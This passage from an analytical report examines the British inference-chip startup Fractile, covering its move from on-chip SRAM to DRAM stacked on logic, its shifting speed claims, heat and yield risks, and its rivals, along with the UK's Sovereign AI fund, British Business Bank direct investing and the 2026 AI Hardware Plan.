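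Designers can avoid moving data across the edge of the chip by putting SRAM on the processor, as Graphcore did, but the hypothetical trillion-weight model would fill more than 1,100 of Graphcore's GC200 chips. The American companies Groq and Cerebras also built chips full of SRAM. Ma and Patterson say that language models soon outgrew these chips and that both companies later had to add external DRAM.

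Fractile now describes a design that bonds DRAM directly to the logic chip, which does the arithmetic. HBM is also a stack of DRAM, but its data travels down the stack and then sideways to the processor. When the memory lies flat against the logic, connections can cover the whole surface where the two chips meet. Hybrid bonding, which joins copper contacts on the two chips without solder, allows about 110,000 connections per square millimetre, according to *A Full-Stack Performance Evaluation Infrastructure for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Accelerators* (2026). The same paper puts the bandwidth per unit area at about ten times that of HBM, and the energy needed to move each bit at 77% to 83% below HBM's.

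The energy saving may matter as much as the speed. *Tasa* (2025) reports that SeDRAM, a stacked memory, uses 0.88 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit, and that HBM3 uses 4.35 times as much. Moving 20 terabytes per second would therefore take about 140 watts with SeDRAM and 610 watts with HBM3. At the 120 terabytes per second that Goodwin's target implies in the example, SeDRAM would need roughly 850 watts and HBM3 roughly 3,700 watts.

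Stacked DRAM holds much more than SRAM but usually less than HBM. The American company d-Matrix plans to release a stacked chip called Raptor in 2027, with 32 gigabytes on each card. The company is aiming for a bandwidth of 100 terabytes per second, according to Digital Citizen's *d Matrix Raptor 3D DRAM Targets 100 TB/s Bandwidth*.

| | HBM beside the chip | SRAM on the chip | DRAM stacked with the logic |
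|---|---|---|---|
| Path of the data | Sideways, across the chip's edge | Within the chip | Vertically, across the whole surface |
| Example | Eight of Samsung's HBM4 stacks | Graphcore's GC200 | d-Matrix's Raptor |
| Capacity | 288 GB | 0.9 GB | 32 GB |
| Bandwidth | 26 TB/s | 47.5 TB/s | 100 TB/s (target) |
| Main drawback | Power use and price | Very little capacity | Heat and difficult manufacturing |

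### How Fractile's design changed

In 2024 Fractile described a different chip from the one it describes now. In a press release that July, it promised "in-memory compute", in which circuits inside the memory would do the calculations, so the chip would not have to move weights to a separate processor. Goodwin told Kahn that this went further than Groq's design, which placed SRAM close to the arithmetic units but kept the two separate.

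That design used SRAM for its memory. Flaherty's *CEO interview*, from early 2025, reports that Fractile was combining SRAM with RISC-V, a free standard for processor instructions, and was about to send a test chip to the foundry. Goodwin said that "a good portion of the chip is SRAM cells". He also acknowledged drawbacks, noting that silicon was becoming more expensive while SRAM was hardly shrinking.

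Press reports still described an SRAM chip in the spring of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic in early talks to buy DRAM-less AI inference chips*, for example, relied partly on Goodwin's 2024 interview with Kahn. In May, Goodwin told the Wall Street Journal that the chip used neither HBM nor on-chip SRAM, according to SiliconANGLE's *British inference chip startup Fractile bags $220M to accelerate token consumption* (2026). He presumably meant that the chip would not store the model mainly in SRAM, since almost every processor has some SRAM for small amounts of working data. By November, Fractile was describing "DRAM and logic stacked in 3D".

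Fractile therefore seems to have changed its main memory from SRAM to DRAM between early 2025 and May 2026. Its comments on manufacturing also suggest this change. In 2024 it said the technology would work with foundries' standard, unmodified processes, but by May 2026 it was listing "foundry process innovation" among its areas of work. The logic chip may retain some of the original circuits, so it could still do part of its calculation inside small blocks of SRAM.

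Fractile could in principle have used DRAM and still done the arithmetic inside the memory. But factories tune their DRAM processes for storage, and *Tri-Stack-PIM* (2026) explains that this leaves room for only a limited amount of logic on a DRAM chip. Ma and Patterson add that programmers would have to cut a model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes to fit the separate banks of memory. The pieces can be about a thousand times larger if the memory and logic are on separate chips placed close together.

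The change was probably a good decision. Models have become larger and contexts longer since 2022, and Graphcore's experience showed the risk of building a fast chip with too little memory. But a test chip built around SRAM provides little evidence of whether Fractile can bond DRAM to logic reliably. Kahn reported that a new chip design takes at least two years to reach full production. If Fractile switched during 2025, a launch in 2027 leaves it little time to correct mistakes.

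### Claims of 10, 25 and 100 times the speed

Fractile's published speed claims differ by a factor of ten.

| Date | Claim | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 100 times faster and 10 times cheaper | Nvidia's GPUs |
| May 2026 | 1,200 tokens per second, or 30 times faster | A typical 40 tokens per second on existing chips |
| June 2026 | 100 times faster | "Existing systems" |
| November 2026 | 25 times faster at a tenth of the cost | Existing hardware |
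| November 2026 | Up to 10 times faster | Current inference, with no particular chip named |

The July 2024 claim came from computer simulations of the SRAM design. Fractile also said then that it was aiming for 20 times as many operations per watt as any other system that it knew of. Its job advert *ML Runtime Engineer (Mid-Level and Senior)* still included the 100-times figure in June 2026, after the company had moved away from SRAM. This may be old wording that nobody had updated.

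Hart and the website AI Directory both give the figure of 25 times, and AI Directory compares Fractile's chip with GPU-based systems. Part of the drop from 100 could be due to better competing chips. Going by Ma and Patterson's list of HBM generations, the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's leading GPU roughly quadrupled between the H100 of 2022 and Rubin. A chip 100 times faster than an H100 would then be about 25 times faster than Rubin. The match could easily be a coincidence, but a claim of this kind goes out of date quickly if it doesn't name the chip used for comparison.

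Goodwin's most recent figure, up to ten times, is the easiest to believe. It is close to the bandwidth advantage that researchers report for stacked DRAM, and Goodwin gave it after the new design became public. None of the claims specifies a model, context length and number of users. The speed and cost figures may also not apply at the same time, because small batches give the fastest answers and large batches the cheapest. Stanciuc notes that Fractile has yet to demonstrate the gains in a production chip.

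### Heat, yield and bandwidth

Stacking makes a chip harder to cool. In the usual design, which *Tasa* describes, the DRAM lies between the logic and the heat sink. Heat from the arithmetic units must pass through the memory to escape, and each bonded layer adds thermal resistance, according to *Upright DRAM on Logic*. DRAM stores data as electric charges that leak faster when it is hot, so the chip has to refresh them more often, which uses time and power.

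Engineers have several ways round this. *Upright DRAM on Logic* studies memory chips that stand on edge, so that heat can travel straight up through the silicon. d-Matrix puts the logic on top, next to the cooling, but electricity for the logic must then pass through the memory. Phil Chambers of Balderton, a venture firm that invested in Fractile in November, spoke of stacking DRAM "directly on top of logic". If he meant that literally, Fractile has chosen an arrangement that is harder to cool than d-Matrix's.

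Ma and Patterson suggest running the logic at a low speed and voltage, because decode needs relatively little arithmetic. That would work well for a few users who want fast answers. Large batches and prefill need more arithmetic, so a chip that has to stay cool could lose some of Fractile's promised cost advantage. An operator could run prefill on GPUs in other servers, but would then still be buying GPUs.

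Yield, the share of finished products that work, is another risk. Ma and Patterson attribute the rising price of HBM partly to the difficulty of making and packaging taller stacks, and bonding memory to a large logic chip is likely to bring similar problems. If a stack needed four bonding steps and each succeeded 95% of the time, only 81% of the stacks would work, and every failure could waste an expensive logic chip as well as the memory. Fractile is advertising for a *Senior Silicon Substrate & Packaging Manufacturing Engineer* who has run programmes to improve yield and has worked directly with Taiwanese packaging companies.

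The bandwidth of stacked DRAM looks sufficient, in theory, for Goodwin's target. *Tasa* gives SeDRAM's bandwidth as 34 gigabytes per second for each gigabit stored, 6.2 times that of HBM3. At that rate, enough memory to hold the hypothetical trillion-weight model would supply 272 terabytes per second, limiting it to 2,720 tokens per second with one user. But HBM is improving too. A 36-gigabyte SeDRAM stack would reach about 9.8 terabytes per second, only three times the speed of Samsung's HBM4 stack. To be ten times faster than the GPUs on sale in 2027, Fractile would probably need a better memory than SeDRAM, or large savings elsewhere in the system.

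*DeepStack* notes that the largest models do not fit on one chip, even with stacked DRAM. Fractile must therefore also build a fast network between chips, and any delay in that network will reduce the speed that the memory makes possible.

Software was one of Graphcore's weak points, and Goodwin told Kahn that Fractile was developing its software alongside the hardware. The advert for a runtime engineer mentions connecting the chip to vLLM and SGLang, free programs that many companies already use to run language models. If the connection works well, customers could try Fractile's chip without rewriting much of their code.

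### Rival inference chips

d-Matrix is the closest rival, since Raptor also combines logic with stacked DRAM and is also due in 2027. The company projects 2,121 tokens per second for each of 32 users with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open model, and 785 with the newer Kimi K3. It also expects about 1,000 tokens per second for each user with a model of around 3 trillion weights and a context of a million tokens. HotHardware, which reported these projections from a conference in August 2026, noted that d-Matrix did not seem to have given a live demonstration. Still, d-Matrix names the models and, in two cases, the number of users, which makes its projections easier to check later than Goodwin's 1,200 tokens per second.

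d-Matrix also appears to be further ahead in manufacturing. Its earlier chip, Corsair, went into full production in 2026, and it has made a test chip called Pavehawk to try out the stacked memory, according to Knight (2026), in *Raptor chip stacks 3D DRAM to tackle inference memory limits*. In the interview that Knight wrote up, Satyam Srivastava of d-Matrix told John Furrier of theCUBE Research that the new memory would have ten times the bandwidth and ten times the energy efficiency of HBM. Fractile's latest claim of ten times the speed would therefore not set it apart from d-Matrix, even if it proves correct.

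OpenAI has designed an inference chip called Jalapeño with the American chip company Broadcom. The newsletter TLDR (2026) reported in August that, in OpenAI's internal tests, the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems and cut response times by a factor of 1.7 to 3.6. These gains are far smaller than those Fractile promises, although OpenAI had a large budget, an experienced partner and close knowledge of the models it wanted to run. OpenAI would also have been an obvious customer for an independent chip company, but now has less need to buy from one.

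Nvidia struck a $20 billion deal with Groq in December 2025 and then launched the Groq 3 LPX, a chip specifically for inference, so Fractile can no longer expect to compete only with general-purpose GPUs. Cerebras, whose chip is the size of a dinner plate, was preparing in May 2026 to raise at least $5.5 billion on the stock market, 25 times what Fractile raised that month. Google and Amazon offer their cloud customers their own inference chips, and OLIX is developing one in Britain.

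## 2025 to spring 2026: the state builds two funds that buy shares

American venture firms led Fractile's $220 million round in May 2026. By then the British state had two investors that could buy shares in such a company. Sovereign AI came from the last of 50 recommendations in a government plan, and had made its first investment that April. The British Business Bank had existed since 2014, but until 2025 it could invest no more than £15 million directly in any one company.

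### From a recommendation to a venture fund

Soon after Labour won the July 2024 election, ministers asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor, to write an AI Opportunities Action Plan, which they published in January 2025. His final recommendation was a new unit that would work with private companies to maximise "the UK's stake in frontier AI", meaning the most advanced models. The unit would set up joint ventures, invest in AI companies and incubate them, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Unpacking the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan*.

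The government agreed to create the unit but did not mention buying shares. Its response, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), gives four examples of how the unit could help companies: providing computing power, providing public data, helping talented staff relocate, and introducing companies to the national security agencies.

The June 2025 Spending Review allocated up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit that would work with the British Business Bank to "support the emergence of national AI champions", according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. This was a quarter of the £2 billion set aside for the whole Action Plan. OMFIF's *Sovereign funds are becoming the new venture capitalists* (2025) dates the unit's launch to July. In November the government named James Wise, a partner at the London venture firm Balderton, as chair of the unit.

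At first the unit paid for research. Liz Kendall (2025), then technology secretary, told a House of Commons committee in December that it had put £8 million into OpenBind, a drug discovery consortium, and was supporting a £5 million fellowship scheme for scientists. The committee had also asked her to define sovereign AI capability and explain how the government would measure it. She replied that Britain needed infrastructure at home to develop and run AI systems, and British companies that could compete with established ones. She gave no measure of either, which makes it hard to judge whether any purchase of shares has increased Britain's capability.

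Kendall launched Sovereign AI as a venture fund on 16 April 2026 at the London headquarters of the self-driving car company Wayve. Its first investment was in Callosum, a London company whose software makes different types of chip work together on the same job, according to the UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. If Callosum succeeds, a data centre could add an unfamiliar chip for part of its work and keep its Nvidia chips for the rest, which would help newcomers such as Fractile.

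Eleven days later, Sovereign AI announced an investment in Ineffable Intelligence, a company founded by David Silver, who used to lead Google DeepMind's research on AI that learns by trial and error. The British Business Bank invested alongside Sovereign AI, as it later did in Fractile. OLIX, the other British company developing an inference chip, later became the fifth company in which Sovereign AI held shares, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*.

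### What Sovereign AI offers a company

Published figures for the size of Sovereign AI's investments vary. Its home page gives a range of £1 million to £10 million, but the page's summary for search engines gives £1 million to £20 million. The news site 150sec also found an upper limit of £20 million on Sovereign AI's site in April 2026. The smaller limit is probably the current one, since Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026), published in May, also gives £10 million. That limit is not absolute, as the UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* calls £1 million to £10 million "typical" and adds that every company's circumstances are different.

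The £500 million has to cover data, computing and other shared resources as well as shares, according to WiredGov's *New package puts AI at the heart of “national renewal”*. At the launch the government mentioned a £282 million offer to support research and development by start-ups, but didn't explain how it fitted into the total. If all of it comes out of the £500 million, only £218 million is left for shares. That would pay for about 22 investments of the largest size, £10 million, compared with 50 if the whole £500 million went on shares.

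Sovereign AI invests on commercial terms alongside private investors. It usually puts in £5 million to £10 million at the seed or Series A stage, according to Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* (2026). Wise said at the launch that companies "must have the potential to be a huge commercial success".

The fund doesn't require companies to stay in Britain. The law firm Travers Smith says in its briefing *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet* that this is probably right, because compulsion rarely produces the best companies, but that the incentives then have to compete with what founders can get elsewhere. An organisation called The New Contract later obtained freedom-of-information responses about the fund, and reported in the New Statesman that the government had attached no conditions to the investments and that American owners held more than a third of the companies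 backed.

The largest incentive is free computing time. Each company can apply for up to a million GPU hours on the public supercomputers, equivalent to using all 5,448 GPUs in Isambard-AI for nearly eight days. In return, Sovereign AI sometimes asks for a right of first refusal, which lets it invest in the company's next round ahead of others. Kendall (2026), in *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, counted five such agreements. Free GPU hours are less valuable to a chip designer than to a company that trains models, because a chip designer's simulations run mostly on ordinary processors.

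Visas may be more useful to a chip company, because Britain is short of chip designers. Sovereign AI pays for up to ten visas for research staff at each company it invests in, and the government promises a decision within one working day. The law firm Lewis Silkin puts the usual cost at between £3,000 and £14,000 a person. Ten visas therefore save a company at most £140,000, and the quick decision is probably worth more than that.

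Sovereign AI will also pay the legal fees of a foreign start-up that wants to "flip" into a British company. In a flip, shareholders exchange their shares for shares in a new parent company in another country. British founders have often flipped their companies to Delaware because American investors prefer it. A flip to Britain changes the company's legal home but does not require it to move its engineers, and a later flip can reverse the change.

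### Who decides at Sovereign AI

The government buys the shares through British Technology Investments, a company it already owned. An investment committee chaired by Sovereign AI's managing partner makes most of the decisions and can approve investments up to a set limit. The company's board may decide exceptional cases. Narayan (2026), in *Sovereign AI Fund*, told Parliament that ministers would set the fund's mission, budget and appetite for risk, but did not give the committee's limit. The committee reports monthly to the company's board and to a separate strategy board.

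This arrangement protects individual decisions from ministers who might favour a company in a particular constituency, and it lets the fund move quickly. Wise told the launch audience that the team had met one company's founders on a Monday, done due diligence (the checks an investor makes before buying) on the Tuesday and decided on the Wednesday. A day of checks may be enough for a small investment in a software start-up with a product to try, but the fund could not test a chip designer's claims about memory and heat that quickly unless it relied heavily on other investors' checks.

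The fund's success will also be difficult to judge. In another written answer on the same day, Narayan said the government would assess value for money by how well the fund grew important AI companies and kept them in Britain, attracted private capital and strengthened the wider industry. He gave no target rate of return. Without one, the government could usually point to success on one of these aims even if the fund lost money.

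### How the British Business Bank invests

Travers Smith argues that Britain has enough money for very young companies but too little domestic capital to help them grow. An investor that usually puts in no more than £10 million can do little about that shortage. At the launch, Wise said founders raising larger rounds would have "a hotline to the British Business Bank".

The British Business Bank invests mostly through private venture funds. *A busier business bank* (Mullen, 2026) reports that between 90% and 95% of the bank's investments are in funds. The bank commits money to a fund, the fund's managers choose the companies, and the bank gets a share of the proceeds when the managers sell. When the bank invests directly, its own staff choose the company and the bank holds the shares itself. It first did this in 2020.

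In July 2025, Louis Taylor, the bank's chief executive, explained the reasons for direct investing to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee (*Financing and scaling UK science and technology*, 2025). The bank had attracted plenty of private money into British venture funds, but much of it came from the United States, and Taylor said that companies tend to drift towards the country their capital came from. He also said that British companies raise about half as much in each round as similar American ones.

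Taylor's example was Pragmatic Semiconductor, which makes cheap chips on flexible plastic and wanted £180 million for a factory in Durham. The bank had backed the company in several earlier rounds but could contribute only £5 million. The National Wealth Fund, another state investor, put in £60 million, and the British asset manager M&G put in £40 million. Taylor wanted the bank to be able to invest sums of that size itself.

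In 2025 the British Business Bank raised the amount it could invest directly in one company from £15 million to £60 million. By then it had 13 people working on direct investments. In October the government raised the limit on the bank's total financial capacity by £10.3 billion to £25.6 billion, according to the UK government's *Statement of strategic priorities to the British Business Bank* (2025). Much less than that is available for shares in technology companies, because £8 billion is for guarantees and the other £17.6 billion covers loans as well as shares. The bank expects to put about £2 billion a year into venture capital, including about £400 million in direct investments.

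The bank has moved quickly towards that target. British Business Bank (2026) reports that its direct investments grew from £290 million in October 2025 to more than £600 million, across more than 50 companies. Bacudo (2026), in *British Business Bank boosts late-stage UK scale-up funding*, dates the announcement to late June. The bank invested £188 million directly in the financial year to March 2026, so at least £120 million of this increase must have come between April and June, if the two figures count the same things. Its first investment in a company is now typically £10 million to £40 million, and it may invest up to £75 million over the long term. That is higher than the limit announced in 2025, perhaps because it includes several rounds.

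### Small stakes in large rounds

The bank's best-known direct investments are much smaller than its limit. In January 2026 it announced a £25 million stake in Kraken Technologies, which makes software for energy companies and was separating from Octopus Energy. The bank called this its largest direct investment so far. In February it invested £25 million in Wayve, as part of a $1.2 billion round led by Eclipse, Balderton and SoftBank Vision Fund 2, according to IT Brief UK's *British Business Bank backs Wayve with £25m investment* (2026).

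Tech.eu's *British Business Bank invests £25M in Kraken Technologies* (2026) reports that Peter Kyle, the business secretary, said the investment was part of a move to keep Kraken in Britain. But the bank supplied only about 3% of the $1 billion that Kraken's investors were putting in, and about 3% of the Wayve round. Holdings of this size give the bank very little voting power, though they might still influence a company through a good relationship with the government or by encouraging other British investors to join.

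Leandros Kalisperas, the bank's chief investment officer, puts more weight on persuading other investors to take part. In UK Private Capital's *A new chapter of scale, speed and ambition* (2026), he writes that the bank invested in Wayve and Kraken partly to encourage British institutions to invest alongside it and partly so that taxpayers would gain if the companies did well. He told Mullen that he wanted pension funds "to feel under pressure" when they saw the bank's investments.

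Whether this works depends on additionality, the extent to which public money causes something that would not have happened without it. Taylor told the Lords committee that the bank had to attract £3 of private money for every £1 of its new capital for industrial strategy, and had attracted more than £4 over its ten years. Wayve far exceeded both figures, with about £35 from other investors for every £1 from the bank, but one would also expect a ratio that high if the round would have gone ahead without the bank. The ratio is better evidence of additionality in a case like Pragmatic's, where public investors supplied a large part of the money.

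The bank mostly joins rounds that other investors lead, so a private firm has usually negotiated the price. This gives taxpayers some protection against overpaying, if the private investors are careful. Kalisperas said the bank might lead in exceptional cases where others struggle to set a price. The British Business Bank's *Five-year Strategic Plan* (2025) commits it to taking more risk, including by providing the first capital in some deals for emerging technologies.

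The bank invests beside venture funds, which have to return money to their own investors, usually by selling their shares or listing the company. Kalisperas told Mullen that the bank shares their interest in an exit and is "subject to the same market disciplines". An attractive foreign takeover bid could therefore suit the bank as an investor, even though one reason ministers gave for investing was to keep companies British.

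Lord Drayson, a former science minister, asked Taylor why the bank did not use golden shares, which give a government a veto over certain decisions, such as a sale. Taylor replied that a shareholder who could block what was good for everyone else would put off investors in later rounds. Drayson objected that British companies had kept leaving under the existing approach, and pointed to France's firmer policy on ownership. Taylor said he did not think the government had given the bank an explicit mandate to act that way.

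| | Sovereign AI | British Business Bank (direct investing) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Grow important AI companies and anchor them in Britain | Help growing companies raise money and stay in Britain, and attract pension funds |
| Usual stage | Seed and Series A | Mostly later rounds |
| Size of investment | Typically £1 million to £10 million | Typically £10 million to £40 million at first, and up to £75 million over time |
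| Money available | Up to £500 million, including some for data and computing | About £400 million a year |
| Return required | Commercial terms, but Narayan gave no target rate | Commercial returns, earned alongside private investors |
| Accountability | Reports to a government-owned company and a strategy board; ministers answer to Parliament | Has its own board and publishes annual accounts; ministers set its priorities |

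Together, the two investors can put roughly £70 million into a single round, based on Sovereign AI's £10 million and the bank's £60 million. Fractile's second round of 2026, in November, raised more than £500 million, over seven times as much.

### Conflicts of interest

In May 2026 Suzanne Ashman became managing partner of Sovereign AI, and therefore chair of its investment committee. She had spent a decade as an investor at the London venture firm LocalGlobe and its sister fund Latitude, according to Sovereign AI (2026). This experience is useful for the job but could create conflicts of interest. Companies that LocalGlobe owns shares in may ask Sovereign AI for money, and venture partners often keep a share of the profits from their old investments after they leave.

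Two of the written questions that Members of Parliament put to ministers about Ashman's appointment concerned her independence. One was about conflicts arising from her venture capital roles and personal connections, and the other was about whether connections to "former senior political figures" had influenced the choice. Ashman is married to Euan Blair, a son of the former prime minister Tony Blair. Neither question contained an accusation of wrongdoing, and nothing in the replies suggests any.

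Narayan gave both questions the same answer. Ashman had been the strongest of more than 60 candidates in a three-month, five-stage competition, and ministers had not been involved in the choice. She takes no part in decisions that might conflict with her personal or financial interests, under arrangements she had agreed with the department's most senior civil servant.

That is a reasonable system, but outsiders cannot check how it works in a particular case. Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) repeats the promise of recusal but names no companies or shareholdings. The government has published more about others in similar positions. For Ian Hogarth, the investor who chaired its AI Safety Institute, it listed his venture firm, his directorships and the steps agreed to manage any conflicts. A similar list for Ashman would show which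 investments she should stay out of.

Wise's position raises a similar question. He kept his job at Balderton when he became chair, according to ITPro's *UK government targets 'sovereign AI' gains*. Balderton helped lead the Wayve round that the British Business Bank joined, and it invested in Fractile in the same round as Sovereign AI. A venture firm can benefit when a public investor buys into one of its companies, because the company gets more cash and a sign of official approval. One parliamentary question asked what part the fund's chair would play in approving investments. Narayan described the independent committee in reply but did not mention the chair. Wise may well have no vote, and the overlap does not show that he influenced any decision.

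Recusal has not always settled such concerns. In September 2026 Clifford, who had proposed the unit, resigned as chair of ARIA, the government's research funding agency, over his job at the AI company Anthropic. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that the chair of a parliamentary committee welcomed the resignation but still wanted to see the conflict-of-interest assessments.

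### What the two investors disclose

Sovereign AI names the companies it invests in but does not publish the amounts. When the fund invested in Ineffable Intelligence, the government said it regarded the figures as commercially sensitive, as most venture capital funds do. The Freedom of Information Act allows a public body to withhold information that would harm someone's commercial interests, but only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

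The British Business Bank has published the size of several of its investments, which weakens the case for secrecy. Besides the bank's stakes in Wayve and Kraken, Mullen lists £15 million for the voice AI company PolyAI, £5 million for the satellite company SatVu and £2.3 million for the digital healthcare company Evaro. All three were raising money from private investors at the time, and publication did not stop the deals. But the bank does not always publish the amount, and both it and Sovereign AI kept theirs private when they invested together in Ineffable.

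Some of the missing information should still become public. A British company that issues new shares must tell Companies House, the public register, how many it has issued and at what price. A private company must also list its shareholders there, usually once a year. Anyone can then look for British Technology Investments on the list and estimate what it paid, though often many months after ministers announce the deal.

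## June to October 2026: the AI Hardware Plan and a new government

Liz Kendall launched the AI Hardware Plan at London Tech Week on 8 June 2026. It offered British chip companies customers as well as money, along with test facilities and help in training engineers. Six weeks later Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister and abolished Kendall's department. The new government kept the plan and its budget, but increasingly defended them as a way to rebuild British industry.

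### The case for British AI chips

The UK government's case is that, although a few large companies sell most AI chips, developers increasingly want different chips for different jobs, such as training, inference in data centres, and inference inside a robot or a camera. A start-up that cannot match Nvidia at everything might still beat it at one of these jobs. Chips that use less energy for each answer would also let a data centre with a fixed power supply serve more users.

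Inference chips fit this argument better than other processors do. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks, so relying on an unproven supplier is a big risk. Inference jobs are smaller, so a customer can try a new chip on a few servers and stop if the results disappoint. But Nvidia, Google and OpenAI have also designed inference chips, so even if the market becomes more varied, it may not become much easier for a start-up to enter.

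Besides processors, the plan covers photonic links between chips, sensors for robots and vehicles, and power electronics. The government also counts hardware security as a British strength, mainly because of CHERI, a British technology that builds protection against common memory faults into the processor.

Ministers use "sovereign capability" to mean something short of self-sufficiency. Kendall wrote in the foreword that Britain should have "strength, resilience, and strategic leverage" in the most important areas, while still buying from established global suppliers. Leverage is the most concrete of the three. If foreign data centres depended on a chip that only a British company could design, other governments would have a reason not to cut Britain off from the chips it needs. No British AI chip start-up is close to that position. A fabless company is also vulnerable to this kind of pressure,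 since a foreign government could stop its foundry from supplying it.

The plan has three goals: to build globally competitive AI hardware companies in Britain, to get British technology into as many AI systems as possible, and to make Britain a leading place for this work. It sets no number or date for any of them. Kendall gave MPs no measure of sovereign capability in December 2025 and did not add one in the plan.

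In the press release *A decisive shift to power British AI*, the government said that the world market for AI chips would reach $1 trillion in the early 2030s. As an illustration, it said that a 5% share would bring Britain $50 billion (about £36 billion) in revenue. A study that the government published on the same day put the revenue of the whole British semiconductor industry at £10.6 billion in 2024/25, and forecast £17 billion in 2030 if growth was high. The £36 billion from AI chips alone would be about twice that forecast.

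The $1 trillion figure may also be a mix-up. In the plan, it is a forecast for all semiconductors by 2030. When the UK government repeated the AI version in August, it linked to a McKinsey article about the whole semiconductor industry. The AI forecast could still come true, since Nvidia's data centre revenue was running at more than $400 billion a year by October, but there is much less evidence for the 5% share.

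### What the £1.1 billion contains

The government described the plan as worth "over £1.1 billion". Five of the plan's budget lines add up to £1,118 million, so the government probably counted those.

| Budget line | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer for the AI Research Resource | £750 million | £400 million for chips |
| AI hardware innovation | £120 million | Grants, prototypes, joint research and at least £20 million for a testing laboratory |
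| Hardware security research | £18 million | Work on memory security, among other things |
| Skills | £80 million | Bursaries, doctoral training and work with schools |
| Playground Global fund | Up to £150 million | Money from the British Business Bank |

The £500 million for Sovereign AI appears to be separate, although ministers presented the fund as part of the plan. They also called the £1.1 billion "public and private investment", but all five amounts come from public bodies.

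The supercomputer, due in 2030, will be "heterogeneous", using several kinds of processor, each for the work it does best. Of the £400 million for chips, £150 million is the advance market commitment for new inference chips, and £250 million is for other specialised chips later. Another £350 million is left for the rest of the machine, including chips from established suppliers. The government hoped British designs would form "a crucial part" of the system but did not promise them a share of the money.

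£400 million is a lot to spend on chips for a public research machine. It would buy about 18,000 of Nvidia's top chips at $30,000 each, more than three times the number of processors in Isambard-AI. But the commercial market is far larger. Nvidia's data centre business takes in that much about every 11 hours, so a chip company worth billions of pounds will need much larger customers.

The £120 million for innovation has to support a whole industry, and Fractile alone raised more than that in May. The money will matter most to younger companies that still need to build a prototype. The testing laboratory, called the Scaling Inference Lab, may be more useful to Fractile. Companies run real AI workloads on new hardware there and show the results to large buyers, and the research agency ARIA had already put £50 million into it. Fractile has published speed claims without stating the model or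 the number of users, and results from an outside test could include both.

The Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (December 2026) announced that the laboratory's extra money would rise to £25 million. It also announced £9.8 million for a machine at Durham University on which British companies can demonstrate their chips to customers and investors.

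The skills money will pay for 1,200 undergraduate bursaries over three years, a £12 million doctoral training centre in chip design, and extra support for 500 PhD students. If all the bursary holders and those 500 PhD students joined the industry, they would fill about a sixth of the shortfall of 10,400 workers that the government expects by 2030, though some of them would have joined anyway.

### How much of the money was new

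Ministers had already announced part of the package. In November 2025 they had promised £100 million for the advance market commitment, according to techUK's *New package puts AI at the heart of national renewal package*, so only £50 million of the £150 million was new. Of the £80 million for skills, £45 million was new. The British Business Bank's £150 million is an investment the bank hopes to earn back, and it falls within the larger budget ministers gave the bank in October 2025.

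The government called the supercomputer's £750 million "new" in June 2026 but did not explain whether it was in addition to the more than £1 billion promised for the AI Research Resource in 2025. If it was, the plan contained about £833 million of new spending, leaving out the bank's money and the £100 million already announced. If the £750 million came out of the earlier promise, the new spending was about £183 million.

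### The Playground Global fund

Playground Global is a Silicon Valley venture firm that invests in companies developing difficult hardware or science. One of its partners is Pat Gelsinger, the former Intel chief executive, who put his own money into Fractile in 2025. Playground agreed to run a new fund for British AI hardware companies and to open its first office outside the United States. The British Business Bank would invest up to £150 million in the fund, its largest ever investment in a fund.

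*Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit* presented the money as a cornerstone commitment, a large early promise that helps a fund manager persuade other investors to join. The deal still depended on due diligence and legal negotiations.

Playground can check a chip designer's technical claims, which a general investor would find difficult, and it knows many of the American companies that might buy the chips. Gelsinger promised "deep technical expertise" and access to a global network, which could be worth as much as the cash to an engineer with a prototype and no customers.

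The choice of an American manager is in tension with the bank's reasons for investing. Louis Taylor, the bank's chief executive, had told the House of Lords that companies tend to drift towards the country their capital came from. A Californian firm will choose the companies and help to decide when to sell, although most of the fund's capital may be British. The government said the fund would help companies "grow and stay in the UK", but announced no condition requiring them to stay.

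The fund is also too small to support a company like Fractile for long. If Playground divided £150 million equally among ten companies, each would get £15 million, about 3% of what Fractile raised in November. Investing in Fractile would create a conflict of interest too, because Gelsinger already owns shares in it.

### Reactions to the plan

The government's press release included praise for the plan from organisations with something to gain, so these comments are weak evidence of what the wider industry thought. James Regan of Oriole Networks, which makes optical links between chips and was already using the Scaling Inference Lab, called the plan "exactly the kind of coordinated ambition the UK needs". Arm, which had just agreed to help with the skills programme, and the UK Semiconductor Centre, which will help to design the innovation programme, also welcomed it.

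Starmer announced a sovereign compute strategy on the same day as the plan, according to Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026). Some executives evidently did not think the government's efforts were enough. Koopman (2026), in *Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants*, reports their warning in October that Britain could become dangerously dependent on foreign companies without a comprehensive sovereign strategy.

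Ministers largely agreed about the danger. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said two days before that report that Britain "cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas". Kendall had also anticipated the complaint about strategy, admitting in the plan's foreword that support for the industry had been "individually strong but fragmented" and presenting the plan as the remedy. But by October her department no longer existed, and several others had divided up its work.

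### Burnham breaks up the science and technology department

Burnham took office on 21 July 2026. Kendall left her post, and Patrick Vallance stepped down as science minister for personal reasons, according to *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister* (Stanciuc, 2026). Rishi Sunak had created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology three years earlier.

Burnham split the work three ways, as the Institute for Government explains, though early reports had described a merger with the business department. Science and innovation went to the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, under Jonathan Reynolds. Digital services and online safety went to the culture department. Responsibility for AI moved to the Cabinet Office and a new office for the prime minister.

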